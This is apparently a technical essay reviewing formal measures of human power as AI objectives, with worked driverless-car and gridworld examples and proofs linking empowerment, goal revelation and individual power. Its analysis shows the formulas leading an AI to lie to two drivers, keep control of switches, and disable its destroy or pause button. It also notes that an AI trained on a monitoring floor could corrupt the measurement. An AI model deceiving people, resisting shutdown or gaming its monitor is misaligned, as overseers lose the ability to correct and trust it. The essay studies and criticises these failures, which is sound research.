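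The size of the loss also depends on the reference policy. In the simplified layout, the bystander loses 1.32 bits from the push if the reference assistant stays put. The loss is 0.99 bits if the reference assistant picks among its four moves at random, because it would then block the exit a quarter of the time. If the reference assistant always blocks the exit, the loss is zero.

The choice of baseline can also make harmless behaviour look harmful. Suppose a ward's old assistant fetched things for two patients and its replacement serves only one of them. The replacement disempowers the second patient compared with the old assistant, but not compared with having no assistant. The formula doesn't determine which comparison is right, because that depends on what help the second patient was entitled to expect.

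## Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power across goals and people

The joint assistant's plain sum of scores ignored inequality between the user and the bystander, and the scores measured influence over later positions, not whether either person could get what they wanted. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham designed a measure that deals with both problems. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they listed the behaviour they wanted from an AI and chose formulas to encourage it. A year later, in *A Fair Objective*, they derived nearly the same formulas, using axioms where they could. In both versions, the AI estimates how well a person could attain each possible goal, combines these estimates into that person's power, and then combines power across people, time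 and uncertain futures.

### Capability: how well a person would do if they tried

A goal is a set of states. For the driverless car, "be at the clinic" is the set of all states in which the passenger is at the clinic, whatever the battery level or the time of day. The AI has a list of possible goals for each person, and every state must belong to at least one goal on the list. This requirement is weak, because a single goal containing every state would satisfy it.

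For each goal g on the list, the AI calculates a capability from the present state s:

C(s, g) = 1 if s belongs to g, and otherwise γ · E[C(s′, g)], where s′ is the next state.

If the modelled world ends before the person reaches the goal, the capability is 0. Applying the formula step by step gives the discounted probability of reaching the goal. The same calculation gave the street corner a value of about 0.69 for a passenger who asks for the clinic.

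To find the probabilities of the next states, the AI assumes that the person acts as they would if they wanted g, and that everyone else acts as they do on average across their own possible goals. It uses its own actual policy, which is the same for every g because the AI doesn't know the person's goal. So if the car always drives home, the passenger's capability for reaching the clinic is 0, a loss that relative reachability would miss.

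Heitzig and Potham's model of how a person acts allows for mistakes. In most of their examples, the person sometimes follows habit and otherwise chooses noisily. When choosing noisily, they are e^β times as likely to take an action that is sure to succeed as one that is sure to fail. With four destination buttons, a passenger with β = 3 presses the right one 87% of the time, and one with β = 5 does so 98% of the time.

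Six axioms constrain capability. Among other things, they require that it depend only on the probabilities of events, that it be 0 exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, and that it stay below 1 until they reach it. The axioms don't fully determine the formula, since a rule that counted a 50% chance as 0.25 would also satisfy them. Heitzig and Potham call their choice of the plain probability pragmatic because it is the simplest rule that fits.

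### From capabilities to individual power

A person's individual power, in bits, is

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over all goals g on the list.

Here the axioms do nearly all the work:

- Power depends only on how many goals have which capability, rises with each capability, and responds to a change in one goal independently of the others. Together with continuity, this forces a sum over goals of some function f(C).
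- Adding a goal the person can't reach changes nothing, so f(0) = 0.
- Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power, so f must curve upwards.
- Multiplying every capability by the same discount never changes which of two situations ranks higher. Only a power C^ζ has this property, because the common factor comes out of the sum. With the upward curve, ζ must exceed 1.
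- The power in two unconnected choices adds up. If the passenger picks a destination and a radio station, the sum over all combinations is the product of two separate sums, and the logarithm turns the product into an addition.

Suppose the passenger is at home, with ζ = 2 and, for simplicity, γ = 1. (The axioms require γ below 1, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also allow 1 over a limited period.) If all four destinations are certain, power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the same as a simple count. If the three journeys away from home each succeed 90% of the time, the sum is 1 + 3 × 0.81 = 3.43, and power is 1.78 bits. With ζ = 1 it would be 1.89 bits, so a higher ζ penalises unreliability more heavily.

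The axiom about moving capability is open to dispute. Suppose a car gets its passenger to the clinic 90% of the time and to the coast 50% of the time. A software update raises the clinic to 100% and lowers the coast to 40%. The sum of squares rises from 1.06 to 1.16, so by this measure the passenger has gained power. A passenger who lives at the coast would disagree, but the formula can't account for this because it gives every goal the same weight.

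Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2 partly for its symmetry. A person who can choose any of four outcomes has 2 bits of power, and with ζ = 2 a person whose outcome is drawn at random from the same four has log₂(4 × 1/16) = −2 bits. The symmetry holds only if the list of goals includes later outcomes but not the present situation. Under the 2026 rule that every state belongs to some goal, the person has always attained at least one goal, so power never falls below 0.

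Near-duplicates and worthless options are also a problem for the list of goals, because every entry counts separately. Heitzig and Potham recognise that some goals come in many more variants than others and that someone could manipulate the list. One of their proposals is to make every state a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. Someone would still have to decide how to describe the states, though, and near-duplicate states would count separately. Another is to extract a list of typical human goals from a language model. That list would probably include the clinic and leave out the quarry, but the AI would then be relying on evidence about what people in general want, even if it assumed nothing about this passenger's goals in particular.

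### Combining people

The formula for several people is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people,

where ξ is a positive number that sets how strongly the AI objects to inequality. With ξ = 1, the value used in 2025, each person adds the reciprocal of their effective number of options, and the AI tries to make the total small. Two people with 2 bits each add 1/4 + 1/4, which gives P = 1. If one has 5 bits and the other 0, they add 1/32 + 1, which gives P = −0.04. This reverses the ranking that a plain sum gives.

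This form follows from several axioms, including one of inequality aversion borrowed from welfare economics. Another, more unusual axiom requires that adding an all-powerful person to the population leave P unchanged, so the measure concentrates on people who lack power. The AI will still take options from one person if others gain enough. With ξ = 1, Heitzig and Potham calculate that taking one option from a person who has many options requires giving at least two new ones to an equally powerful person, or at least five to someone with twice as many.

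The measure gives special protection to a person's last choice. Losing it takes their power from 1 bit to 0 and raises their term from 1/2 to 1. Increasing the power of another person who has 1 bit lowers that person's term by less than 1/2, however large the increase, so no gain to that one person can make up for the loss. Heitzig and Potham relate this to minimal individual rights.

The protection weakens as the population grows. If two other people go from 1 bit to 3, their terms fall by 0.75 in total, and an AI with ξ = 1 would take away the first person's last choice to achieve this. Heitzig and Potham show that, in general, no gains to k other people with 1 bit each can outweigh the loss of one person's last bit if k ≤ 2^ξ − 1. Protection against a thousand others therefore requires a ξ of about 10, and against eight billion, about 33. With ξ = 10, someone with 3 bits counts about a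 thousand times as much as someone with 4, so the AI would focus almost entirely on whoever has the fewest bits.

The measure protects a person's other choices less than their last remaining one. In the simplified hallway, pushing the box into the exit reduces the bystander's reachable cells from five to two and increases the user's from one to five. The total falls from 1.2 to 0.7, so an AI with ξ = 1 would push the box if its only alternative were to stand still. If it could step out of the way, it would do that instead, because the total would fall further, to 0.45.

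Heitzig and Potham keep the set of people fixed. Every person adds a positive amount to the total, so P falls with each additional person, however powerful. Two people with 2 bits each give P = 1, and three give 0.42. If the AI could influence how many people are born, it would have a reason to prefer fewer. They mention population ethics as an unsolved problem for very large settings.

### Time, uncertainty and soft maximisation

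The AI's long-term score combines the values of P at successive times u, starting from the present time t:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣ^(u−t) · 2^(−ηP))^ρ]

Here γᵣ is the AI's own discount factor, η sets how strongly it avoids uneven power over time, and ρ sets how strongly it avoids uncertainty. For a single person and ξ = η = 1, two days with 2 bits each contribute 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, while a day with 1 bit followed by a day with 3 contributes 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. Ignoring the discount, the AI prefers the even pair because its total is smaller. The axioms would also permit a plain sum of P over time or a formula that favours uneven power, but Heitzig and Potham chose a form that favours evenness and avoids uncertainty.

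The table shows how much of the measure the axioms fix.

| Layer | Form the axioms allow | Choice left to the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | a transformed average of the next state's capability | the plain average, multiplied by γ |
| Individual power | log₂ Σ C^ζ, with ζ above 1 | ζ = 2 |
| Power across people | −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), with ξ above 0 | the size of ξ |
| Power over time | a plain sum or one of two exponential forms | the form that favours evenness |
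| Power under uncertainty | a plain average or one of two exponential forms | the form that avoids risk |

The designer of the world model also has to be careful about endings, because every step adds to the total the AI minimizes and a modelled world that has ended adds nothing more. For example, a passenger who has 2 bits of power at every step adds 0.25 per step, so with γᵣ = 0.99 the total approaches 0.25 × 100 = 25 over a very long life. A fatal crash that ends the model adds 1 and nothing afterwards, so the AI would prefer the crash. If the state after the crash instead repeats for as long as the passenger would have lived, it adds about 100 and the AI avoids the crash. In their examples, Heitzig and Potham let a permanent state such as a coma repeat forever, which is the safe way to model it.

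The AI chooses actions at random, with probabilities proportional to 2^(βᵣQ), where Q is the long-term score expected after an action and βᵣ sets how strictly the AI maximises. With βᵣ = 5, an action that is better by 1 bit is 32 times as likely, and one that is better by 0.1 bits is only 1.4 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham avoid strict maximisation because the AI's model may be wrong and because the measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, which a strict maximiser might sacrifice completely.

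Softness also has a drawback, because an AI that chooses at random will occasionally choose badly. Heitzig and Potham imagine a switch that destroys the world and note that such an AI would press it with some small probability. They suggest that the AI plan as if it will act very randomly, so that it stays away from such switches, and then act less randomly than it assumed.

### Menus and confirmations

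Several predictions about the AI's behaviour follow from the formula for individual power. Suppose the AI can offer any number k of options, each of which fulfils a different goal. A person who chooses noisily picks the right one with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), so their power is

log₂ [k · (e^β / (e^β + k − 1))^ζ].

Setting the derivative to zero gives k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 options.

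| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 1.60 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 |

An AI that maximised channel capacity would offer as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham present their limit on menu size as a way to avoid overwhelming people, but the limit is generous. At the best menu size, a person picks correctly with probability about (ζ − 1)/ζ, which is one half for ζ = 2 however careful the person is. A passenger offered 19 destinations would end up in the wrong place nearly half the time, and the AI would rate this above a menu of four that they usually get right. For people to choose correctly nine times in ten, the designer would need ζ = 10, and the best menu for β = 3 would then have two options.

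The AI will also sometimes ask for confirmation. In the model, the person wants either A or B and gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time. The AI commits itself to act once the person has given the order and confirmed it k − 1 times. If the answers don't all match, they start again. More confirmations catch more mistakes but take longer, and the person discounts delay. The person's capability for the goal they want is

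γ^k (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ^k q), where q is the probability that the answers don't all match.

With a 10% error rate and γ = 0.99, one confirmation is best (k = 2, since k counts the order itself). Heitzig and Potham had reported that the AI asks twice, but their earlier formula left out the delay in the final, successful round.

| Confirmations after the order | Capability, 2026 formula | Capability, 2025 formula |
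|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.964 | 0.984 |
| 2 | 0.958 | 0.988 |
| 3 | 0.941 | 0.980 |

Both calculations assume that the AI cares only about the person's present power. If it also cares about later power, Heitzig and Potham expect it to ask for confirmation more often when the action is irreversible, because the person keeps the choice for as long as the AI delays. This is a mild form of the hovering lander. In this model, the AI eventually obeys because it committed in advance to a fixed number of confirmations.

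### Commitments, and beliefs about other people

The AI has a reason to commit to how it will respond because people do better when they know this in advance. Suppose it can do A or B for someone, who has two unlabelled buttons for choosing between them. The person presses one at random, so they get what they want half the time, and with ζ = 2 their power is log₂(2 × 1/4) = −1 bit. If the AI ignores the buttons and always does A, their power is 0 bits. If it labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, a person with β = 3 presses the right one 95% of the time and has 0.86 bits of power. The AI therefore commits to the labels, without guessing whether the person wants A or B. If there were fewer buttons than goals, it would group goals that are best served by the same behaviour.

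Heitzig and Potham prove in general that, with one perfectly rational person and an AI able to bind itself to any plan, the AI does best to commit at the outset to the plan it would have followed anyway. In the 2025 version, the AI has an incentive to commit because Heitzig and Potham assume the person expects the worst action the AI hasn't ruled out. They chose this assumption to create the incentive, not for realism.

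The same reasoning can lead the AI to deceive people, because changing what they believe about each other can improve their results. An example from Heitzig and Potham can be pictured as two drivers meeting at a narrow bridge, where each can push on or give way. The table shows each driver's chance of getting what they want.

| | Second driver pushes on | Second driver gives way |
|---|---|---|
| First driver pushes on | 1/6 each | first 1, second 1/3 |
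| First driver gives way | first 1/3, second 1 | 3/4 each |

Each driver does best to give way if the other pushes on, and to push on if the other gives way. If both have correct beliefs, one pushes on and the other gives way. But if the AI makes each believe that the other will push on, both give way. The AI lies because, with ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the total it minimizes is 16/9 + 16/9 ≈ 3.6 with the lie and 1 + 9 = 10 with correct beliefs.

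Heitzig and Potham say this might be justified, because the lie raises the drivers' combined chances. But the driver who would have crossed for certain is left with a three-quarters chance. The example also lasts only one round, so neither driver can find out and stop trusting the AI. As a fix, Heitzig and Potham propose penalising the AI for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the AI predicts, which would give it a reason to share its predictions.

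The AI may also gain power itself without seeking it. In another example from 2025, it opens a series of boxes of switches, more than half of which have labels that only a robot can read. The AI hands over the readable switches immediately because they raise the person's power. It keeps the rest because handing over switches the person can't use would delay opening the next box, and it ends up controlling more of the world than the person.

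### Help that could be harmful

A dangerous option adds to a person's power until they use it. Heitzig and Potham consider a pill that puts its user into a permanent coma. Suppose someone can attain 100 goals while awake but only one, staying alive, while in a coma. With γᵣ = 0.99, the AI provides the pill only if the person's chance of taking it at each step is below about one in a million.

Unlike channel capacity, this measure can justify the fence at the top of the stairs. But the calculation for the pill uses only the probability that the person takes it, not their reasons. The AI would withhold it as firmly from someone who had thought about the decision for years as from someone equally likely to swallow it by accident.

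### The pause button and the destroy button

Corrigibility was the whole aim in Potham's work with Max Harms, while here it has to follow from the pursuit of human power. Heitzig and Potham consider an AI with a pause button, which the person can reverse, and a destroy button, which they can't. The AI can disable either. Suppose a person can attain 90 goals without the AI's help and 100 with it, and each working button adds one goal, because the person might simply want to press it. (The 2026 paper labels these numbers as bits, but its calculation treats them as numbers of goals, as the 2025 version did.)

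If the person destroys the AI, they lose its help for good, so the AI usually disables the button that destroys it. With γᵣ = 0.99 and an AI that is paused 1% of the time, the formulas imply that it disables this button once the chance of destruction exceeds about 0.08% per step. A pause is a smaller loss, so the AI leaves the pause button working unless it expects to spend too much time paused.

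How much is too much depends on how useful the AI believes it is. The next table applies the 2026 formula to three levels of usefulness.

| Goals without the AI | Goals with the AI | AI disables the pause button if paused more than |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 9% of the time |
| 50 | 100 | 1% of the time |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1% of the time |

These thresholds depend on how we count the button. Under the measure's axiom about unconnected choices, a pause button should add one bit, which doubles the number of goals instead of adding one. On that count, the AI in the first two rows would never disable the button, and the one in the third would do so only if paused more than 11% of the time. Either way, the AI disables the button at a lower pause rate as its help becomes more valuable, which is the wrong direction for a very capable system.

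Heitzig and Potham reply that the AI refuses to be paused or destroyed only when refusing raises human power, so it is unclear whether the refusal is undesirable. But the AI judges this with its own model. If it overestimates how much it helps, it will disable the button just when people need it. Heitzig and Potham's example can't represent this, because the person presses the buttons with fixed probabilities and a press never prevents any harm. The button has value only as one more thing the person might want to do. If the AI's model included the possibility that it was doing damage and that people would notice, it would have more reason to keep both buttons. Potham and Harms's corrigible AI doesn't need this calculation, since it shuts down when its principal tells it to.

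### One experiment with a locked door

The 2025 paper's only experiment has one simulated person and one robot in a small gridworld. A locked door separates the person from the square they want to reach, and only the robot can fetch the key. The robot doesn't know which square the person wants to reach, so it treats every open square as a possible goal.

In the first phase of training, the program learned how the person would behave for each possible goal, assuming the person made some random mistakes. In the second, it trained the robot to raise the person's long-term power, with ζ = 2, ξ = 1, η = 1.1, βᵣ = 5 and both discount factors at 0.99. The program used tabular learning, which stores a separate estimate for every combination of state and action and so works only in very small worlds. In all five runs, each with a different random seed, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door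 and moved out of the person's way.

This shows that the method can be made to work, and that a robot can learn a sequence of helpful steps without being told the goal. But the experiment does little to test what is new about the measure. Unlocking the door lets the person reach more cells, so counting reachable cells would also reward it. With only one person, the experiment couldn't test the rule for inequality. The robot had no menus to offer, no commitments to make and no off-switch, so the predictions about those rest on small calculations. The paper also doesn't compare the robot with any other assistant.

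Larger tests would need approximations. Heitzig and Potham describe a version with neural networks but report no results from it. They were unsure whether the second phase would always settle on a stable answer, because the robot's policy and the person's power affect each other. They promise a companion paper with scalable algorithms and tests, which doesn't seem to have appeared yet. They still consider tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings crucially needed.

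### Power that rests on a model of human error

Most of the AI's considerate behaviour in these examples, including how many options it gives people, depends on its numerical estimates of human fallibility. The person's β sets the length of the menu, and ε sets how often the AI asks for confirmation. The AI decides whether to hand over the pill or keep the buttons working based on what it expects the person to do with them.

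An AI that overestimates β can offer a person too many options. Heitzig and Potham suggest that people typically err between 0.1% and 5% of the time, which corresponds to a β between about 7 and 3. Suppose a passenger's true β is 3 but the AI believes it is 7. With ζ = 2, the AI offers 1,096 options and calculates that the passenger has 8.1 bits of power. In fact, the passenger finds the right option 1.8% of the time and has −1.5 bits, less than if they had no choice and the car always drove home.

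The AI might not discover the mistake, because its score comes from the model and not from whether the passenger arrived. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and lists of goals, and so "wishful thinking", particularly about human behaviour. They call for thorough, independent red-teaming of the whole approach, in which outsiders would search for failures, including in the world model and the choice of goals.

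The error rate is also hard to measure without knowing people's actual goals, which the approach tries to avoid using. If a passenger presses "coast", they may want to go to the coast, or they may have meant to press "clinic". Nobody can tell which from a record of button presses without knowing what the passenger wanted. Researchers could assign goals to volunteers and count their mistakes, but people may be more or less careful when the goal is their own. Heitzig and Potham also suggest a compromise in which the AI gradually forms beliefs about a person's actual goals and weights the sum accordingly. The faster it learned, the more it would behave like the AI in an assistance game, and the more a wrong guess about the goal would harm the person.

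## Two proofs that a high score can hide an absence of power

Individual power is calculated from a list of goals, while empowerment leaves goals out. In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra, Heitzig and a third author related the two through another quantity, goal revelation, which measures how much can be inferred about a person's goal from what happens. They then proved that empowerment can be high even when nothing the person wants is within reach, and that the same is true of goal revelation.

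### What an observer learns about the goal

Suppose someone watches the driverless car's trip without hearing the request, and tries to work out where the passenger wanted to go. Beforehand, the four destinations are equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Goal revelation is the average amount by which watching reduces this uncertainty:

Rev = H(G) − H(G | path)

G is the person's goal, and the path is the sequence of states over a fixed number of steps. The observer knows how a passenger with each goal would behave. If the car obeys, the destination reveals the goal, so revelation is 2 bits. If the car always drives home, revelation is 0. With N equally likely goals, revelation can never exceed log₂ N. The equal probabilities are the observer's assumption. The robot doesn't use them or know the goal.

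Revelation can fall short of log₂ N for two reasons. Different goals may lead to the same behaviour, as when one passenger wants to swim, another wants to meet a friend, and both say "coast". Different behaviour may also lead to the same path, as when the car drives home whether the passenger says "home" or "coast". Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that these two effects add up to exactly the remaining uncertainty. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, the path reveals at most 1 bit, however well the person carries out their plan.

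### The chain of bounds

The main theorem puts four quantities in order:

floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information in the person's real actions ≤ empowerment

The last inequality holds because empowerment is a maximum over all possible ways of acting, including the person's real behaviour.

The middle inequality holds because the goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so anything the path reveals about the goal must have passed through those actions. The actions can also carry information unrelated to the goal. Suppose a passenger leaves at one of three steps, picked at random. With four destinations and three departure times, there are 12 equally likely paths, so the actions carry log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits, only 2 of which concern the goal.

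The proof must cover people who react to what they see. If a passenger watches a coin toss that nobody controls and nods when the result matches their wish, the result and the nod together reveal the wish, although the result alone carries no information about it. The usual argument fails here because it requires that the path add no information about the goal once the actions are known. The theorem therefore uses directed information, which counts only the information each action gives about the states that follow it, and relies on James Massey's 1990 result for channels with feedback.

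For the first inequality, imagine that the observer guesses the goal by checking which one the person reached. If people usually reach their goals, the guess is usually right, and a known theorem, Fano's inequality, limits how much uncertainty can remain. The floor is

B = log₂ N − h(e) − e · log₂(N − 1), with e = 1 − 2ᴵ/N

where I is individual power, e is the highest error rate the observer could have, and h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. If e is no better than the error rate of a random guess, the floor is 0. The argument requires that no path attain two goals, so only the first goal reached counts.

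The earlier car honours each request 90% of the time and otherwise goes to one of the other three places at random. With ζ = 1, which this theorem allows, individual power is log₂ 3.6 = 1.85 bits. The error rate is at most 0.1, so the floor is 2 − 0.47 − 0.16 = 1.37 bits. This equals the car's empowerment, so all four quantities in the chain are equal here. Individual power is higher than empowerment, which is why the chain uses the floor instead. With Heitzig and Potham's recommended ζ = 2, the floor for the same car drops to 1.00 bit, so the floor can be well below the true empowerment.

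The chain guarantees that high individual power ensures high revelation and high empowerment, but neither ensures any individual power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used the language model Claude for the derivations and the first draft, with one author directing the work. The counterexamples are small enough to check by counting.

### Seven switches and four locked doors

A person stands in a hall with doors to four rooms, and their goal is to be in one of them. The wall has a board of seven on-off switches. The interaction lasts three steps, and at each step the person can try a door, flip one switch or wait. A robot can either unlock the doors and freeze the switches, or free the switches and lock the doors.

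If the switches work, the person can produce eight different results at each step, by flipping any of the seven switches or leaving the board as it is. Trying a locked door has the same effect as waiting. Over three steps that gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 paths, or 9 bits of empowerment.

If the doors work, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or never enter one. That gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 paths, or 3.70 bits.

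A robot that maximises empowerment therefore locks the doors. When a person tries the door of the room they want, nothing happens. The path is the same for all four goals, so revelation is 0 and the person's capability is 0 for every goal. With the doors unlocked, revelation would be 2 bits and the person would be certain to reach any room.

Even two switches give 4.75 bits over three steps, so the example doesn't depend on a large board. The gap also grows with time, because the board adds 3 bits per step while the doors add less and less. Over 100 steps, the board scores 300 bits and the doors score 8.65. The person could use the switches to signal which room they want, but the signal would carry at most 2 bits and wouldn't open the door.

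In the car example, the equivalent is a passenger who controls seven switches for the lights, blinds and seat heaters while the car stays parked with its doors shut. Over three steps, this passenger has 9 bits of empowerment, while a passenger whose car will drive to any of four places has 3.70 bits. Measuring control over the world instead of the display solved the earlier problem of the car with 16 colour themes, but it doesn't help here because the lights and blinds are part of the world.

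Myers and colleagues' effective empowerment is 0 for the parked car as long as passengers who want to go to the clinic keep asking to go there. If they get bored and start playing with the blinds, the score rises.

### Two goals swapped

Now suppose there are only two goals, and an interface has a 0.9 probability of delivering the one the person pursues. Otherwise it ends in a failure that looks the same for both goals. The observer learns the full 1 bit about the goal nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, so revelation is 0.9 bits.

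Then someone swaps the connections, so that pursuing either goal delivers the other. The observer, who knows about the swap, infers the goal from the outcome as easily as before, and revelation is still 0.9 bits. But the person's capability falls from 0.9 to 0 for both goals, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to 0.

The proof for any number of goals works the same way. Each goal leads to some distribution of paths, and revelation depends on how much those distributions differ. Shuffling which goal leads to which distribution doesn't change these differences. So no formula that uses revelation alone can guarantee that a person reaches anything. The same is true of every other measure that shuffling leaves unchanged, including empowerment.

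The table compares the scrambled car, whose passenger has to say "coast" to get home, with the parked car and an obedient one over three steps. Each passenger wants to reach one of four destinations and asks for it at once.

| Car | Empowerment | Information in real actions | Goal revelation | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 3.70 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Stays parked, but seven switches work | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
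| Drives, but scrambles the requests | 3.70 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The proof is limited because it keeps the passenger's behaviour fixed. Someone who takes the scrambled car every day would soon notice the pattern, say "coast" to get home, and regain all their power. The loss lasts only where people can't learn the pattern, for example because they make the choice only once or see its result years later.

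The proof also does not contradict Myers and colleagues' theorem about effective empowerment and reward, because that theorem assumes the passenger already tends to press whichever button actually leads home.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues credit an earlier version of the problem to Reddy, Levine and Dragan, who pointed out in 2022 that scrambling an interface's keys doesn't change how much information the user's commands carry about what happens next. To fix this, they also rewarded interfaces whose users issue consistent commands, assuming that people fumble more when the controls are unintuitive. Capability falls to 0 without needing that assumption, but it requires a list of goals.

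### Fifty thousand random states

Because the examples were built to make the measures disagree, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated worlds with 50 states each. In every state, a simulated person had eight actions, and each action led to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Each outcome was also a possible goal, and the person always took the action most likely to reach their goal.

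The order of the chain held in all 50,000 states. These are the averages, in bits:

| Quantity | Average |
|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.585 |
| Goal revelation | 0.497 |
| Floor from individual power | 0.274 |

Uncertainty about the goal started at log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, and the paths removed about a fifth of it. Of the rest, 1.69 bits remained because the outcomes were noisy and 0.14 bits because two goals called for the same action.

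In each world, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then checked which of the 50 states each measure ranked highest. Empowerment and revelation ranked the same state highest in 57.8% of worlds, and revelation and the floor in 41.8%. Because the floor rises whenever individual power does, the 41.8% also applies to revelation and individual power.

The measures agree more than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest when they compare these rates to a coin flip, because two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time. When the measures disagreed, the difference was usually small. The best state by the floor ranked on average at the 96th percentile for revelation, and the best state by revelation ranked at the 98th percentile for empowerment. Agreement between empowerment and revelation was weaker in larger worlds. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means unrelated rankings, their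 rankings scored 0.86 with three goals and four actions, and 0.70 with eight goals and twelve actions.

In worlds like these, choosing a state by the wrong measure would usually do the person little harm. But the worlds leave out both kinds of failure, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge. Every outcome is somebody's goal, so there are no useless switches, and the person always knows which action leads where. The averages are also weak evidence about an AI that can change its surroundings, because it could create the unusual states where the measures disagree.

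### A floor computed from logs

The floor from individual power requires the chance that a person would reach goals they may not have, which no record of their behaviour contains. So Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another floor from two numbers that an operator could estimate from logs. One is the success rate p, the share of interactions in which the person attained the goal they were pursuing. The other is the chance rate q, the average share of all the candidate goals that an interaction attains, intended or not. Then

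Rev ≥ p · log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) · log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The right-hand side measures how far apart the two rates are, and is 0 when they are equal. Unlike the other floor, this one also works when one outcome can satisfy several goals.

With four destinations, each trip ends at one of them, so the chance rate is 25%. If passengers get where they want 90% of the time, the floor is 0.9 × log₂ 3.6 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.133 = 1.66 − 0.29 = 1.37 bits. Here are three more cars for comparison:

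| Car | Success rate | Chance rate | Floor in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes where asked nine times in ten | 90% | 25% | 1.37 |
| Goes to a random place | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Drives a fixed round of all four places | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Scrambles the requests | 0% | 25% | 0.42 |

The fixed round shows why an operator needs the chance rate. The success rate alone would look perfect.

The scrambled car has a positive floor because failing every time also differs from chance. An operator therefore has to check that the success rate is above chance before treating the floor as a good sign.

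The formula assumes that all goals are equally common, which is rarely true in real logs. Suppose 85% of passengers want to go home and the car always drives home. With a match rate of 85% and a chance rate of 25%, the formula gives 1.15 bits, although the trips carry no information about what each passenger wanted. The proof suggests correcting this by shuffling the recorded goals among the trips and using the share that still match as the chance rate. For this car the shuffled rate is also 85%, so the floor is 0.

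Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using the log-based floor to monitor whether people are gradually losing control to the AI systems they use. Because it is a lower bound, a fall in the floor doesn't prove that people have lost any control. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also warn against training an AI to raise the floor, since the AI could learn to corrupt the measurement.

A high floor doesn't prove that people are in control, either. Suppose the car reads the passenger's calendar and drives to the right place unasked. Like the queen whose servants always brought her favourite dish, the passenger gets what they want without deciding anything. The trips reveal the passenger's goals and the success rate is high, but the passenger's actions during the trip carry no information. The middle step of the chain fails because the goal reaches the car through the calendar instead of through those actions.

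### The goals, the model and the labels

Individual power gives the parked car a low score only because the list of goals contains destinations and no switch settings. Heitzig and Potham's proposal to make every state a goal would remove this protection in the hall with the doors and switches. In three steps the person can flip up to three of the seven switches, which gives 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64 reachable settings. Without discounting, they would have log₂ 64 = 6 bits of individual power with the doors locked. With the doors unlocked, they could be in the hall or in one of four rooms, which gives log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. Maximizing individual power would therefore mean locking the doors, which the measure was supposed to prevent.

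So someone has to decide which goals are worth counting, and an AI that can influence that decision could choose goals that are easy to satisfy. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues announce a companion paper on this problem and a possible fix, but it doesn't seem to have appeared yet. Their current paper does not claim that any of its three measures would be a safe objective by itself.

The calculation can detect the swapped interface only if the AI's model of the person is accurate. If the model wrongly assumes that the passenger knows the scrambled car's code, the modelled passenger presses the right button every time, and the calculation gives 2 bits of individual power to a real passenger who never arrives. The theorem holds for the modelled passenger, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that it applies to the real one only as far as the model is accurate.

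The log-based floor doesn't require the model, but it requires knowing what each person was trying to do, which a goal-agnostic AI was meant to manage without. Asking passengers would give an operator the best labels for their goals. If the operator instead used the place where each passenger got out, the scrambled car would have a 100% success rate and a floor of 2 bits. Using the passengers' requests would expose the scrambling, but it would also count as a failure any passenger who had learned the code and got home by saying "coast".

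Even with the right goals, model and labels, every quantity in the chain is calculated with the AI's present policy held fixed. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) instead counts only what a person can guarantee no matter what messages an AI adviser sends.

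## Power that the AI could withdraw or wear away

Empowerment and individual power are both calculated with the car's policy held fixed, so a passenger who owns an obedient car scores 2 bits on each. A passenger whose car is just as obedient, but has an operator who could stop it at any time and never has, gets the same scores.

Guaranteed power is what a person can secure whatever the AI does within its means. To calculate it, we replace the car's expected policy with the worst one open to it:

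guaranteed capability for a place = max over the passenger's policies, min over the car's possible policies, of the probability of getting there

These capabilities then go into the formula for individual power as before. The table shows the resulting power for a passenger who is at home, makes no mistakes and has four possible destinations, with ζ = 2 and no discounting. This comparison applies the papers' formulas to invented cars and does not appear in the papers themselves.

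| What the operator could do | Expected power in bits | Guaranteed power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Delete the clinic | 2 | 1.58 |
| Stop the car, with the clinic in walking distance | 2 | 1 |
| Stop the car, with nothing in walking distance | 2 | 0 |

In the last row the passenger can still be at home, because they are already there, but can't count on any other place.

### The kind master

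Philosophers have long disagreed about which column measures freedom. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argued that people are unfree if someone else has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master may do as they like, but only because the master allows it. Pettit calls the absence of such power "freedom as non-domination". The guaranteed column is a numerical version of his view, because it depends on what the operator could do.

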